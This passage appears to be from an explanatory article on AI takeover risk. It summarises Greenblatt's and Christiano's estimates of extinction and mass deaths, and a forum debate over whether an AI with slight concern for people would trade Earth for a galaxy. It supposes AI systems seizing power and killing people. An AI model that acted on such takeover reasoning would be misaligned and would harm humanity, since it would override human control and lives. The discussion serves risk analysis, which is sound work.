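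The causes also differ in how many people they would kill. Most of Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction comes from industrial expansion ruining the planet, with about 5 percentage points from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill or transform people. But even if industry didn't wipe people out, he would expect the takeover to kill about a quarter of them on average, so fighting could still kill billions.

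In the forum discussion of the notes, one commenter challenged the idea that slight concern would be enough to save people. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it towards apples. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI that slightly liked people might still prefer the galaxy, because it contains a hundred billion stars.

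Greenblatt replied that he used "slight concern" to mean being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, which already rules out that choice. He added that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, even if they care a great deal about using resources well. The commenter thought this was typical of humans but a poor guide to AIs trained by rewards. Neither had evidence from an actual superintelligence about which kind of concern training would produce.

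Greenblatt and Christiano don't find their lower estimates reassuring. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt thinks that even a takeover everyone survived would leave people without power and make the future much worse.
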